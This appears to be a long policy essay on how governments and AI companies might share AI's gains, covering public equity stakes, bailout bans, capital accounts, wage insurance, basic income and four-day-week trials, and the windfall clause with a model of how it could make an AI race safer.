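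Trump's own investments make the government's conflict of interest worse. He owns tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia shares, according to CBS News, and IBTimes UK reports that his latest disclosure shows he bought up to $265,000 more in September. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently and denies any conflict of interest over Nvidia. Cato's Tad DeHaven thinks the appearance of a conflict is reason enough not to buy.

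### Choosing between an owned and an unowned supplier

DeHaven compares the government to a referee with a personal stake in one of the teams. Suppose a company that the government partly owns offers an agency AI services for $1 billion, and providing them costs the company $700 million. A 5% stake would entitle the government to $15 million of the $300 million profit, so a rival would have to bid below $985 million to save the government money. With a 50% stake, the rival would have to bid below $850 million, so it could bid 10% less than the partly owned company and still lose. Investors who saw this would hesitate to fund the next rival.

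The Intel deal provides some evidence that companies get favours when the government owns a stake in them. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, reports that board papers in the court documents from Paisner's lawsuit record a Commerce Department lawyer telling Intel's finance chief about the benefits of "having a friend in this administration" and what it could do to help Intel, "including with customers". Mallaby cites a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to consider Intel when they next needed chips. The deal also removed terms that had let the government reclaim money or share profits from an earlier $2.2 billion grant.

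According to the same papers, the lawyer warned Intel not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The Daily Beast's *Trump Team’s Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court* reports that Intel's lawyers reject the lawsuit's account and say the company negotiated a mutually beneficial agreement. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can give in to pressure and still get something in return. Rivals such as AMD were not part of the agreement.

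In *AI*, the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, predicts that if the government held shares in AI companies, businesses would choose AI tools partly for political reasons, and AI companies would use government directors to press for rules that keep newcomers out. This is still a forecast. The government has no director at Intel, and companies already lobby for such rules without one.

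Owning the same share of every developer would remove the government's reason to favour one of them but give it a reason to discourage competition. Suppose a price cut would raise one developer's profit by $1 billion and lower its rival's by $3 billion. An owner of only the first company would welcome the cut. An owner of half of both would lose $1 billion, and if it blocked the cut, the public would miss out on lower prices. Because such shared interests can weaken competition, American law bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors. The American Action Forum points out that different officials on different boards would still represent the same owner.

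### Rescuing a failing company

Critics argue that a government that owns part of a company will not let it fail, and that lenders who expect a rescue will charge the company less interest. One percentage point off the interest rate on $100 billion of debt is a subsidy of $1 billion a year, and it encourages the company to borrow more. *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (Townhall, 2026) makes this argument against OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake. Mallaby suspects that the offer is meant to reassure investors, who would expect a government that owned shares to steer contracts to OpenAI.

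But a 5% stake is a poor financial reason for a rescue. If the government gave a failing company $50 billion to protect its existing shares, it would break even only if the gift added $1 trillion to the company's value, which is more than OpenAI was worth in March. With a 50% stake, $100 billion would be enough. The larger danger is political, because a bankruptcy would wipe out the public's shares while the politicians who had praised them were still in office.

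History also suggests that size matters more than government ownership in deciding which firms get rescued. The US government had no stake in the insurer AIG or in General Motors before the 2008 crisis. It rescued them because it feared their collapse would hurt the rest of the economy, and the rescues left it owning about 92% of AIG and 60% of General Motors. It had sold both stakes by about 2013. Trump considered rescuing Spirit Airlines this year and then let it go bankrupt.

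House Democrats Greg Casar of Texas and Maxine Waters of California unveiled a resolution on 28 October to rule out bailouts of AI companies in advance (Luckey 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*). In the draft text, Casar (2026) opposes emergency Federal Reserve loans, capital injections and debt guarantees for insolvent AI companies and for financial firms that had lent to them or invested in them. These companies would instead go through ordinary bankruptcy or the existing procedures for failed banks, and federal help would go to workers and other people harmed by the collapse.

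Casar bases his case on the comparison with 2008. He writes that AI-related companies owe trillions of dollars, much of it to private lenders whom regulators hardly supervise, and that one AI company is worth about 16% of national output. The leading technology company of the 1990s never reached 6%. A crash could therefore hurt the economy, which is also why a government might feel forced to step in.

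Senator Adam Schiff of California was planning a similar resolution in late November, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). He had already argued in the Wall Street Journal that no AI company is too big to fail. Sanders also promises no bailout, but his bill would make that promise harder to keep because the failure of a large developer would reduce every resident's payment.

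Common Dreams reports that Casar wants a vote early in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173, enough to pass the House version. The measure would put members on the record but have no legal force. The Federal Reserve's emergency lending power comes from a statute, and only another statute could remove it.

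### What voting shares could give the public

Supporters of public ownership accept much of the criticism of the current portfolio. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, an article in the left-wing magazine The Nation, complain that Trump's deals involved little or no public debate. But they think the central question is whether the public will get a meaningful say in how a handful of companies change work and public life. A shareholder can vote on the directors who decide what a company builds and whom it replaces, while a tax takes money after those decisions are made. Regulation can also restrain such decisions, but only where legislators foresaw the problem or gave an agency wide powers.

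Wilkins and Tucker say public ownership has limited the movement of jobs abroad at Volkswagen, Renault and British Steel. But a public owner may fail to notice misconduct. The German state of Lower Saxony held a fifth of Volkswagen's votes and had seats on its supervisory board when American regulators exposed the company's cheating on emissions tests in 2015. The American government is Intel's largest shareholder but votes with the board, and Mallaby thinks the company has cut about 15% of its workforce since the government took its stake.

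A shareholder with 5% of the votes can rarely decide anything alone. The argument for public control therefore supports large stakes, which would also do the most to distort the government's decisions about safety and contracts.

Large stakes would also be the most useful to a government that wanted to misuse them. Tom's Hardware reports that the White House barred Anthropic from federal work after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or to control weapons. Anthropic could refuse because the government was only a customer. If officials had controlled half the votes, they could have tried to replace the directors who backed the refusal. Officials could also use those votes to make a reckless company delay a dangerous release. Supporters of large stakes would have to accept that whoever wins the next election will hold both powers.

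### Safeguards and their costs

Each of the usual safeguards deals with part of the conflict.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | Officials using votes for political ends | The government still gains when the price rises | The public has no say |
| Passive index holding | Favouring one large listed company over another | An interest in high share prices generally | A smaller gain if AI companies do best |
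| Independent manager | Ministers directing votes or sales | The Treasury or residents still receive the income | Voters cannot easily remove the manager |
| Ban on bailouts | Cheap credit based on an expected rescue | A later Congress can repeal the ban | No help if one failure spreads |
| Published votes | Secret bargains over votes | Private pressure on companies | Managers may vote to please an audience |

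In the Intel deal, the government has voting shares and usually votes as the board recommends. If a tenth of all votes always goes to the board, its critics need more than 55% of the remaining votes to win, instead of just over half. Intel warned its investors that the deal would reduce their influence. Non-voting shares would have left the balance between the board and its critics unchanged.

An index fund, which buys shares in hundreds of companies in proportion to their value, would only partly reduce the government's conflict of interest, because technology companies now make up so much of the market. If AI companies account for 40% of the index and lose half their value, a $100 holding falls by $20, compared with $50 for a fund that owns only AI shares. Norway's fund goes further by investing entirely abroad, so Norwegian officials don't regulate most of the companies it owns. An American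 fund could copy this only by leaving out the American developers whose gains it was meant to share.

An independent manager could hold shares for the long term and sell them without a minister's approval. Jonathan Hillman, who runs the Council on Foreign Relations' list of deals, suggested to Patterson and Mallaby a single fund whose managers would be somewhat insulated from politics, but said this "may be too much to ask". He also thinks officials spend most of their time choosing investments and very little planning how to sell them. An easier first step would be to move the shares from the Commerce Department to an office with no power over licences or contracts, though the president would still be in charge of both the office and the department.

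A ban on bailouts makes lenders careful before a crisis, but if a developer's collapse threatened banks or pension funds, letting it fail could cost the public more than a loan would. Congress could instead allow loans only on harsh terms, such as wiping out existing shareholders first. The public's shares would be wiped out too, so the government would have less reason to rescue the developer to protect their value.

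Publishing votes is easy, and Norway's fund announces most of its votes five days before each shareholder meeting. But officials can also pressure a company without voting. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, and the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied its members directly. The government owned no Nvidia shares, so it had no votes to publish. To reveal such pressure, officials would also have to publish their contacts with company boards.

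A government could also take a veto over some of a company's decisions without a claim on its profits. Washington's golden share in US Steel, for example, gives it a veto but little reason to care about the share price. A similar share in an AI developer could let the government block a move abroad or the sale of the developer's most capable models to a foreign buyer. This would give the public a say without giving the Treasury a financial stake that safety rules could reduce, although a president could still trade the veto for favours. The share would raise no money, so a government that wanted to spread AI's gains would also need a tax.

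## Capital accounts, income support and shorter hours

A government that raises money from AI, by taxing it or owning part of it, has to choose how to distribute that money. It can give people assets before they lose any pay, or replace part of their income afterwards. It can also change the terms of work so that fewer people lose their jobs. Suppose AI takes over a translator's work in 2031. An investment account opened for her now would have five years to grow, unemployment benefit would begin after she was laid off, and a four-day week at her bureau might keep her employed.

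Anthropic (2026) proposed measures of all these types in its Economic Policy Framework, published in June. It sorts them by how high unemployment rises.

| Unemployment | Measures with some design | Measures only listed or briefly described |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Capital accounts for every American, starting with children, young adults and workers exposed to AI | Wage insurance, tax credits for keeping staff, easier occupational licensing, training grants, job matching |
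| About 10% | Unemployment insurance that lasts longer automatically and uniformly across states | Help for particular industries, payments for basic needs once insurance runs out, rules on how fast firms replace workers |
| Above historical peaks | Longer insurance, with payments moving towards the same amount for everyone | Basic income, AI wealth funds, shares for workers, much larger capital accounts, new taxes, public spending on care and teaching jobs |

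Even for the better-developed measures, Anthropic does not propose an amount for each account or a rate that would trigger longer unemployment insurance. For the third scenario, it writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". The boundary of that scenario is also unclear, because American unemployment peaked at 14.8% in April 2020 and at about 25% in 1933.

The rules on how fast firms replace workers could matter more than anything else in the middle row. Anthropic would support them at about 10% unemployment if they applied to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to its rivals. Anthropic does not describe what the rules would require.

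### A capital account started at birth

The United States already has capital accounts for children. Trump Accounts, which opened in July 2026, are tax-deferred investment accounts for Americans under 18 who have a Social Security number. The Treasury enrolled 60 million children automatically from October, which brought the total to more than 70 million, according to BOL News' *Musk pledges SpaceX shares as Trump accounts top 70 million*. A citizen born between 2025 and 2028 also gets $1,000 from the government if a parent requests it. Families, friends and employers can together add up to $5,000 a year.

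If the investments return 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 deposited at birth becomes about $2,400 at 18 and $24,000 at 65. A child whose family also adds $5,000 every year has about $143,000 at 18, roughly sixty times as much. By late November, about 3 million people had contributed just over $1 billion to the accounts. Even if each of them gave to a different child, about 95% of accounts had received nothing from relatives or friends.

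Children normally cannot withdraw money before the year they turn 18, according to PLANADVISER. After that, the account follows most of the rules for a traditional retirement account. The owner can withdraw money for purposes such as tuition or a first home, but usually pays a penalty for other early withdrawals. The account is therefore of limited use as income to a laid-off 19-year-old.

The law also restricts what the accounts can hold. Rules that the IRS (2026) proposed in August would require the money to stay in low-cost funds that track an index of mainly American shares until the end of the year the child turns 17. The statute, quoted in the Federal Register, excludes any index of a single industry, so a fund of AI companies would not qualify. Children still own many AI shares indirectly through funds that track the S&P 500.

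Anthropic wanted the accounts to hold shares in AI companies directly, and the Treasury has since made that partly possible. Temporary rules issued on 30 September let the accounts receive donated shares in listed American companies, according to Financial Express' *Trump Accounts explained*. Donors must give to a group of at least 5,000 children, which they can define by age, place or family income. The account must generally keep the shares for five years or until the growth period ends, whichever comes first, and parents cannot refuse or sell them. Anthropic's shares could now qualify, but OpenAI's could not until the company goes public.

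Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted any government stake in AI companies to go into these accounts. If 70 million children shared the 5% of OpenAI that Altman suggested, each would get about $610, and a 5% stake in Anthropic would add about $1,250. Adults would get nothing from the accounts, although they would be the first to lose their pay.

SpaceX, the rocket company that also develops AI, has promised one new share to every active Trump Account, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has promised a second from his own holding. The gifts depend on the necessary approvals, and the two shares would be worth about $255 at a recent price. Existing shareholders pay for the first share through dilution. Although enrolment is automatic, parents still have to activate the account, according to Mint's *SpaceX to donate one share each to active Trump Accounts*, so children with the least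 organised parents will probably miss out. Children who get the shares will hold a risky asset that their parents cannot sell if the price falls.

Anthropic's version would help more people because it would eventually include all working-age adults and allow withdrawals for retraining or moving house. But an adult's money has less time to grow. At the same 5% return, a 45-year-old's account would need about $30,700 now to reach $50,000, about a year's pay, at 55. Giving that much to 200 million adults would cost roughly $6 trillion. Anthropic concedes that the accounts would grow too slowly to make up for jobs lost soon. *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income* (Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger, 2025) also presents larger capital incomes as a complement to other policies.

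### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone who has lost a job takes a worse-paid one. The United States ran such a scheme for workers over 50 who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. It covered half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years, if the new job paid less than $50,000.

Under those terms, a worker who lost a $60,000 job and took one at $44,000 would get $8,000 in the first year and the remaining $2,000 in the second. If she could otherwise draw $500 a week in unemployment benefit, the new job alone would pay $346 a week more than the benefit. Wage insurance would raise that gap to $500 in the first year, giving her a stronger reason to accept the job now.

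Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared otherwise similar workers on either side of the scheme's age limit. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the next two years. Over four years they earned about 26% more, mainly because they went back to work sooner. The scheme paid for itself through extra tax and lower spending on unemployment benefit. In the example above, each week the worker returns early saves the government $500 in benefit and brings in about $129 in payroll taxes, so the government recovers the $10,000 if she returns 16 weeks sooner.

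A Canadian experiment found a much smaller effect. Its organisers offered randomly chosen displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. Bloom and colleagues (2001) concluded that the offer did little to get people back to work. Anthropic cites this study and a discouraging German evaluation alongside the American one.

All of this evidence comes from economies where most laid-off people could find some other job. Wage insurance pays nothing to someone who stays unemployed. If the worker's best offer were $20,000, she would be owed $20,000 a year and would reach the $10,000 limit in six months, even though her loss might be permanent. In its third scenario, Anthropic would raise the limits and extend the payments. That would help people who still had work, but governments would be subsidising a growing number of very low-paid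 jobs.

### Paying firms to keep their staff

A retention credit cuts a firm's tax bill if it keeps workers it might otherwise replace with AI. Suppose a worker costs a firm $70,000 a year and AI could do her job for $50,000. The firm would save $20,000 by replacing her, so the credit must be worth at least that much to change its decision. If the price of AI falls to $10,000, the credit must be worth at least $60,000.

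Most of the credits would also go to firms for keeping workers whose jobs were never at risk. If a firm had 100 employees and would otherwise have replaced ten of them, a $20,000 credit for each employee would give it $2 million a year, or $200,000 for each job saved. Anthropic's version limits the credits to firms that adopt AI and move workers into "substantially different roles". Inspectors would have to decide when a role was different enough, and firms would have an incentive to rewrite job titles. The pandemic's Employee Retention Credit attracted widespread fraud.

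Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, likes the general idea and has suggested that government incentives could encourage firms to retrain or move workers or offer them early retirement, according to *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess* (Angelo, 2026). Research that Anthropic cites found that similar subsidies save jobs during a temporary shock but can also prop up unproductive firms.

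*Brief #14* from Windfall Trust, a group that studies how to share AI's gains, points to a different problem with retention credits, which protect people who already have jobs but do nothing for graduates who haven't been hired. The early sign of disruption may be that firms stop hiring. Anthropic's own framework opens with evidence that employment has grown more slowly among entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

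### What an automatic trigger has to specify

OpenAI's automatic safety nets are meant to avoid waiting for a new vote in Congress, which can delay support by months. The extra help would include more flexible unemployment benefits and end once conditions stabilised, according to The Decoder. OpenAI did not propose the thresholds that would start it.

Anthropic would rely mainly on the unemployment rate, because it is familiar and the government measures it regularly, while also watching wages and the labour share. But the rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. In a town with 95 people in work and five looking, unemployment is 5%. If AI removes six jobs and everyone keeps looking, it rises to 11%. If four of the newly jobless stop looking, it rises only to 7.3% (7 ÷ 96), too low to set off a 10% trigger.

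Anthropic's own model of the economy in 2030, released in September, illustrates the problem. In its middle scenario, employment in cognitive occupations, such as office and professional work, falls by 3.9% from its mid-2026 level, but unemployment across the economy reaches only 4.6%, below even the 5% scenario in the policy framework. The model also leaves out the fall in spending when people lose their income (Fortune, 2026), so actual unemployment could be higher.

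The United States already has an automatic scheme, Extended Benefits. One of its triggers, which states can choose to adopt, adds weeks of unemployment insurance when the three-month average unemployment rate is at least 6.5% and at least 10% higher than in the same period of either of the previous two years. The second condition works in a recession but not in a lasting slump. If unemployment jumped from 4% to 8% and stayed there, the extra weeks would stop in the third year, because the rate would no longer be higher than in either of the two years before.

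A working rule needs to settle at least six things in advance. The right-hand column gives one possible version.

| What the law must fix | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | It should count people who have stopped looking | Share of people aged 25 to 54 in work, averaged over three months |
| Threshold | A moving baseline makes lasting job loss look normal | Two percentage points below the 2025 average |
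| Area | One region can collapse while the national figure barely moves | Each state separately, plus the whole country |
| Support | Families need to know what they will get | 26 extra weeks of insurance at the usual rate |
| Money | Payments should not wait for a vote | Permanent funding, approved in advance |
| End | An early cut-off removes help while jobs are still missing | After six months within one point of the baseline |

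A two-point drop nationally would mean about 2.6 million fewer people in work. A lower threshold would bring help sooner but cause more false alarms. The economist Claudia Sahm's recession indicator, which compares recent unemployment with its low over the previous year, signaled a recession in the summer of 2024, but none followed. The best rule might start with cheap measures, such as extra help with job search, and add expensive ones only if the signal lasted.

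Governments also have to be able to deliver the payments. During the pandemic, many American states were using old computer systems that took months to pay emergency benefit extensions and made billions of dollars of improper payments. Anthropic wants governments to replace these systems before any trigger is needed, which seems the most useful part of its framework to act on immediately.

Lawmakers must also decide whether claimants have to show that they lost their jobs because of AI. Searchlight, a Washington policy institute, warns in *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* that OpenAI's mention of "industry-specific displacement" could lead back to the narrow eligibility rules of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the now-defunct programme that included the American wage insurance scheme. A translator whose bureau lost its clients to a rival using AI would struggle to prove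 the cause. According to Windfall Trust, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) recommends a limited, modernised version of the old programme. Searchlight has the better argument on fairness, since people who lose their jobs for other reasons need the money just as much, but the narrower programme costs less.

The evidence for longer unemployment insurance is fairly strong. Anthropic cites studies of the Great Recession and the pandemic in which extended benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work. Ganong and Noel (2019) found that household spending dropped by about 12% when benefits ran out. In both downturns the jobs eventually came back. If jobs lost to AI do not, each extension only postpones the drop in spending, so Anthropic would gradually replace payments based on past wages with a common minimum.

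### A basic income and what it costs

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Paying $1,000 a month to each of 342 million residents would have a gross cost of about $4.1 trillion a year, or about 13% of national output. The net cost would be much lower, because most taxpayers would get back part of what they paid.

Take a country of three people, with a 20% tax on all income that pays each of them $12,000.

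| | Income before | Tax | Payment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earnings | $0 | $0 | $12,000 | +$12,000 |
| Office worker | $40,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 | +$4,000 |
| Business owner | $140,000 | $28,000 | $12,000 | −$16,000 |

The gross cost is $36,000, but only $16,000 moves from one person to another. The tax still affects decisions at its full rate, since everyone keeps $80 of each additional $100 they earn. Both figures matter, because the net cost alone understates the burden and the gross cost alone makes the policy look unaffordable.

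If the owner replaces the office worker with AI and keeps her $40,000 salary as profit, the same tax still raises $36,000, so the payments continue. But the office worker's income falls from $44,000 to $12,000, while the owner's rises from $124,000 to $156,000. Restoring her old income through a basic income alone would mean paying everyone $44,000, which would take a 73% tax. Paying only her an extra $32,000 would take a tax of about 38%, but she would lose the extra money if she found work.

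Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, combines the two approaches. People who lose their jobs to AI would get longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance for a limited time. Everybody would also get a small "digital dividend", paid for by a tax on the digital sector. If jobs became scarce across the whole economy, the government could enlarge the dividend using a payment system that already existed.

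Replacing existing benefits with a basic income would cut the cost but could hurt people who rely on those benefits. The average retired worker gets about $2,000 a month from Social Security, so replacing that with a $1,000 basic income would halve the payment.

The largest recent American trial tested a payment of this size. Vivalt and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, randomly assigned 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 to receive $50 a month. Sam Altman helped fund the trial. The larger payment reduced the share of people in work or looking for it by two percentage points, and recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less. Their yearly income from other sources was about $1,500 lower than the comparison group's, which offset about an eighth of the $12,000 they received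 each year.

Finland's government gave 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018 and let them keep it if they found work. Employment hardly differed from the comparison group's in the first year. In the second year, recipients worked 78 days on average, about six more than the comparison group, but a change in benefit rules that year makes the cause uncertain.

Neither trial could show how a national scheme would affect prices, wages or taxes, because the recipients were a tiny part of the population and did not fund the payments. Alaska's dividend reaches nearly everyone and has no end date. Jones and Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states and found no effect on total employment but a rise of 1.8 percentage points in part-time work. The dividend is far smaller than a basic income, so this is only weak evidence about the effects of a payment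 people could live on.

These trials mostly test whether cash makes people work less. That matters while employers need workers, but if AI did most of the work, it would matter much less than whether the payments were large enough and whether politicians kept paying them. The American trial raised the income of poor households who mostly still had jobs, whereas someone who lost a $60,000 income and received $12,000 would have 80% less to live on.

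Anthropic may help to fill some of these gaps. Alongside Amodei's essay in June, it committed $200 million to research, including trials of income support and of "worker stakes in AI-driven growth". The American trial paid out about $40 million, so the whole fund could cover the payments for about five trials of that size. Even with that many trials, it would be hard to reproduce an economy in which work was permanently scarce.

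### Efficiency dividends and portable benefits

OpenAI's proposals on work would benefit employees before anyone lost a job. An "efficiency dividend" would give them part of what a firm saves by using AI, as higher pay, better benefits or shorter hours. OpenAI suggested that firms whose costs fall could put more into pensions, health care and childcare.

Firms have little reason to shorten hours at full pay on their own. Suppose a firm spends $100,000 a week on 100 workers, and AI costing $5,000 a week lets them produce the same output in 20% less time. If the firm lays off 20 people, its costs fall to $85,000. If it keeps everyone at full pay on a four-day week, they rise to $105,000. A subsidy of $5,000 a week would make the four-day week as cheap as not using AI, but matching the cost of layoffs would take $20,000. The firm could instead keep hours the same and sell 25% more, if enough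 customers wanted the extra output. OpenAI mentions incentives but doesn't propose an amount.

Portable benefits follow workers from job to job. Most working-age Americans get health insurance through an employer, and the average family plan cost about $27,000 in 2025, of which the worker paid less than $7,000. Someone who lost her job and kept the plan would pay nearly four times as much. If employers instead paid into an account in her name, she would keep the balance and the same insurer when she changed jobs. But the contributions would stop if she lost her job, so portability helps people who change jobs much more than people who cannot find one. Governments would have to take over the contributions in a lasting slump.

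OpenAI and Anthropic also want more paid work in care and teaching. OpenAI would add a "family benefit" for people who look after relatives. Anthropic would spend part of any surplus from AI on jobs in fields already short of staff. Hiring in those fields would be worthwhile even if AI displaced few workers. The wages would have to come mostly from taxes, since many people who need care cannot pay much for it.

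### What the four-day-week trials found

OpenAI asked governments to encourage trials of a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and with "output and service levels constant", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*. Successful trials would lead to a permanently shorter week, or paid time off that workers could save up. Cutting the week from 40 hours to 32 without reducing output requires a 25% rise in output per hour. A 10% rise would allow a week of about 36 hours.

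Fan and colleagues (2025) studied six-month trials of a shorter working week at 141 organisations in six countries, with 2,896 employees. Burnout fell, and job satisfaction and health improved, compared with 285 employees at 12 firms that did not change their hours. In the British part of the programme, 56 of 61 organisations continued the shorter week after the trial. Revenue rose by about 1.4% on average among the 23 that supplied figures. Average hours fell only from 38 to 34, which means many employees did not reach a 32-hour week.

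The gains in wellbeing are believable, but the evidence on business results is much weaker. The organisations volunteered, and those that expected shorter hours to fail probably stayed away. Many participants also prepared by cutting meetings and other wasted time, which they can do only once. A hospital ward or a bus company, where someone has to be present all day, would have to hire more people or buy machines to do the work.

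Evidence from compulsory cuts in hours is less encouraging. In 1982 France cut its standard week from 40 to 39 hours and raised the hourly minimum wage so that low-paid workers' monthly pay would not fall. Crépon and Kramarz (2002) compared people who had been working 40 hours with similar people already working slightly less, and found that between 2% and 4% of the affected workers lost their jobs because the reform made an hour of their work more expensive. A law imposing a 32-hour week at full pay on every employer would raise hourly labour costs by 25%, and firms whose productivity had not kept up would have a new reason to replace people with AI.

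## Companies' own promises: the windfall clause and shares set aside for the public

A company can promise part of its profits years before it earns them, without the legislative majority a government needs to raise money from AI. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) sets out the best-known version of such a promise. An AI developer that signs the clause agrees to donate a set share of its profits if they become so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could explain them. The aim is for developers to sign before any of them has a serious prospect of earning that much.

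### The trigger and the percentages

The clause measures a firm's annual profit as a share of world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year, now roughly $120 trillion. The proposed rates rise like income tax brackets, and each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. The table shows how to calculate the payment for a developer that earns $2 trillion a year, nearly eight times Nvidia's current pace.

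| Profit as a share of world output | Slice of profit at today's output | Rate | Payment on $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | First $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | Next $1,080 billion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | Next $10,800 billion | 20% | $160 billion |
| Above 10% | Everything over $12 trillion | 50% | $0 |

The firm would owe $170.8 billion, or 8.5% of its profit. US corporate tax could take up to $420 billion of the same profit, so the clause would add to taxation but fall far short of replacing it.

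The 1% bracket is deliberately small so that a firm approaching a windfall can show that it means to pay, and so that the payment system is tested before large sums depend on it. No rate reaches 100%, so a signatory always gains by earning more. At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia's annual profit would be about 0.2% of world output, and it would owe about $1.4 billion a year if it had signed. OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing because they earn far less than the $120 billion threshold.

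Because the brackets grow with the world economy, a signatory owes less on the same profit when the world is richer. In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion, owes $488 billion. In an economy of today's size, it would owe $771 billion.

The schedule also has an obvious weakness because it treats each signatory separately. If the $2 trillion firm split into two equal companies, each would owe $8.8 billion and the total would fall by about 90%. The clause would need a rule like the one in the Sanders bill, which adds together companies under common control. A developer could also spend its income on research and report little profit. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes and creative accounting, and think careful drafting would solve only part of the problem.

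### Why a firm might sign early

Promising to share a windfall has a low expected cost because the windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a firm with a 1% chance of earning that $5 trillion, which would then owe $488 billion every year forever. Discounting at 10% a year, they estimate the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, though the same inputs actually give about $1.1 billion. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $414 million in cash, measured in the same prices. A big technology company could afford either amount, and would gain goodwill and show that it took its public commitments seriously.

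The low expected cost also matters legally. American directors must act in the company's interest, but courts give them wide latitude over donations and judge a decision by what directors knew when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to share options. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. He made more than $5.3 billion when he exercised them in 2012 and 2013, but nobody could reasonably have valued the grant at billions in 2005.

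Signing the clause was cheap for the leading developers, but their shareholders would probably now see it as a real cost. Anthropic's listing valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Investors who want an 8% return would pay that price only if they expected profits equivalent to at least $120 billion a year, the level at which the clause's first payments begin.

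O'Keefe and colleagues don't specify who should receive the money. They say distributors should weigh how much good it does, whether anyone can hold them to account, whether the public sees the process as fair, and whether developers would still be willing to sign the clause. The money could retrain workers, pay for community work that the market doesn't reward, or support people who lose their jobs. It could also be spent in other countries, which tax revenue seldom is.

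*The Windfall Clause* concedes that taxing windfalls might be better overall, and would allow a clause that excused firms from giving more once their taxes and donations together passed a reasonable limit. Its main argument for the clause is practical, since a few firms are easier to persuade than a political majority.

### How a shared prize could make a race safer

The clause was meant to spread wealth, but it might also reduce the temptation to cut corners on safety. Bova, Müller and Harack tested this in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) by adding the clause to Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's 2016 model of an AI race.

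In the model, each firm chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its system causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a firm down, so a firm's score is its capability minus its safety, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner gets a prize worth 1, but a disaster leaves every firm with 0. If a rival wins safely, a loser gets 1 − e. Here e, the "enmity", measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster.

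Suppose e is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2 in capability. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, its rival could win by choosing just under 0.4. The rival would then expect a payoff of 0.4, compared with 0.3 for staying behind, so it would take the risk. The leader has to lower its own safety until overtaking stops being worthwhile. That happens at 0.4, where the rival expects 0.2 either way. In general,

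leader's safety = lead ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1,

and here the chance of disaster is 60%.

Now suppose every firm has pledged a fraction τ (tau) of the prize to good causes. Losing hurts less, because part of the prize goes to something the loser also values. Let d measure how bad a firm considers it for those causes to receive the prize, again compared with a disaster. The clause replaces e in the formula with

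e × (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τ × d).

If d is 0.2 and the firms pledge 65% of the prize, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The leader can then be completely safe without losing the race. Its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.87, even though it gives away most of its winnings, because without the pledge it would probably end up with nothing. The loser's payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.70.

This is why Bova and colleagues find that firms have more reason to sign when a race is more dangerous. In their standard case with two firms, the average chance of disaster is 23%, and the firms would gain by pledging the whole prize as long as d is below about 0.4. With five firms, the same formulas give a 45% chance of disaster, and the firms would gain as long as d is below about 0.67. Bova and colleagues also find that firms that sign early rarely want to leave once they learn who is ahead, although the leader would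 like a weaker clause.

The result depends on several assumptions. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so one foreign developer or late entrant could stop it. Firms must trust the winner to pay when it is richest and hardest to sue. A disaster must hurt every firm equally, since a firm that expected to survive a rival's accident would worry less about causing one. The prize must also be divisible. A founder who wants to be first, or to decide how the technology develops, loses that chance when a rival wins, however much money the rival donates.

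In other cases the clause has little or no effect. If the leader is so far ahead that it would be fully safe anyway, signing only costs it money. If firms dislike the chosen causes almost as much as a disaster, sharing the prize barely changes their behaviour.

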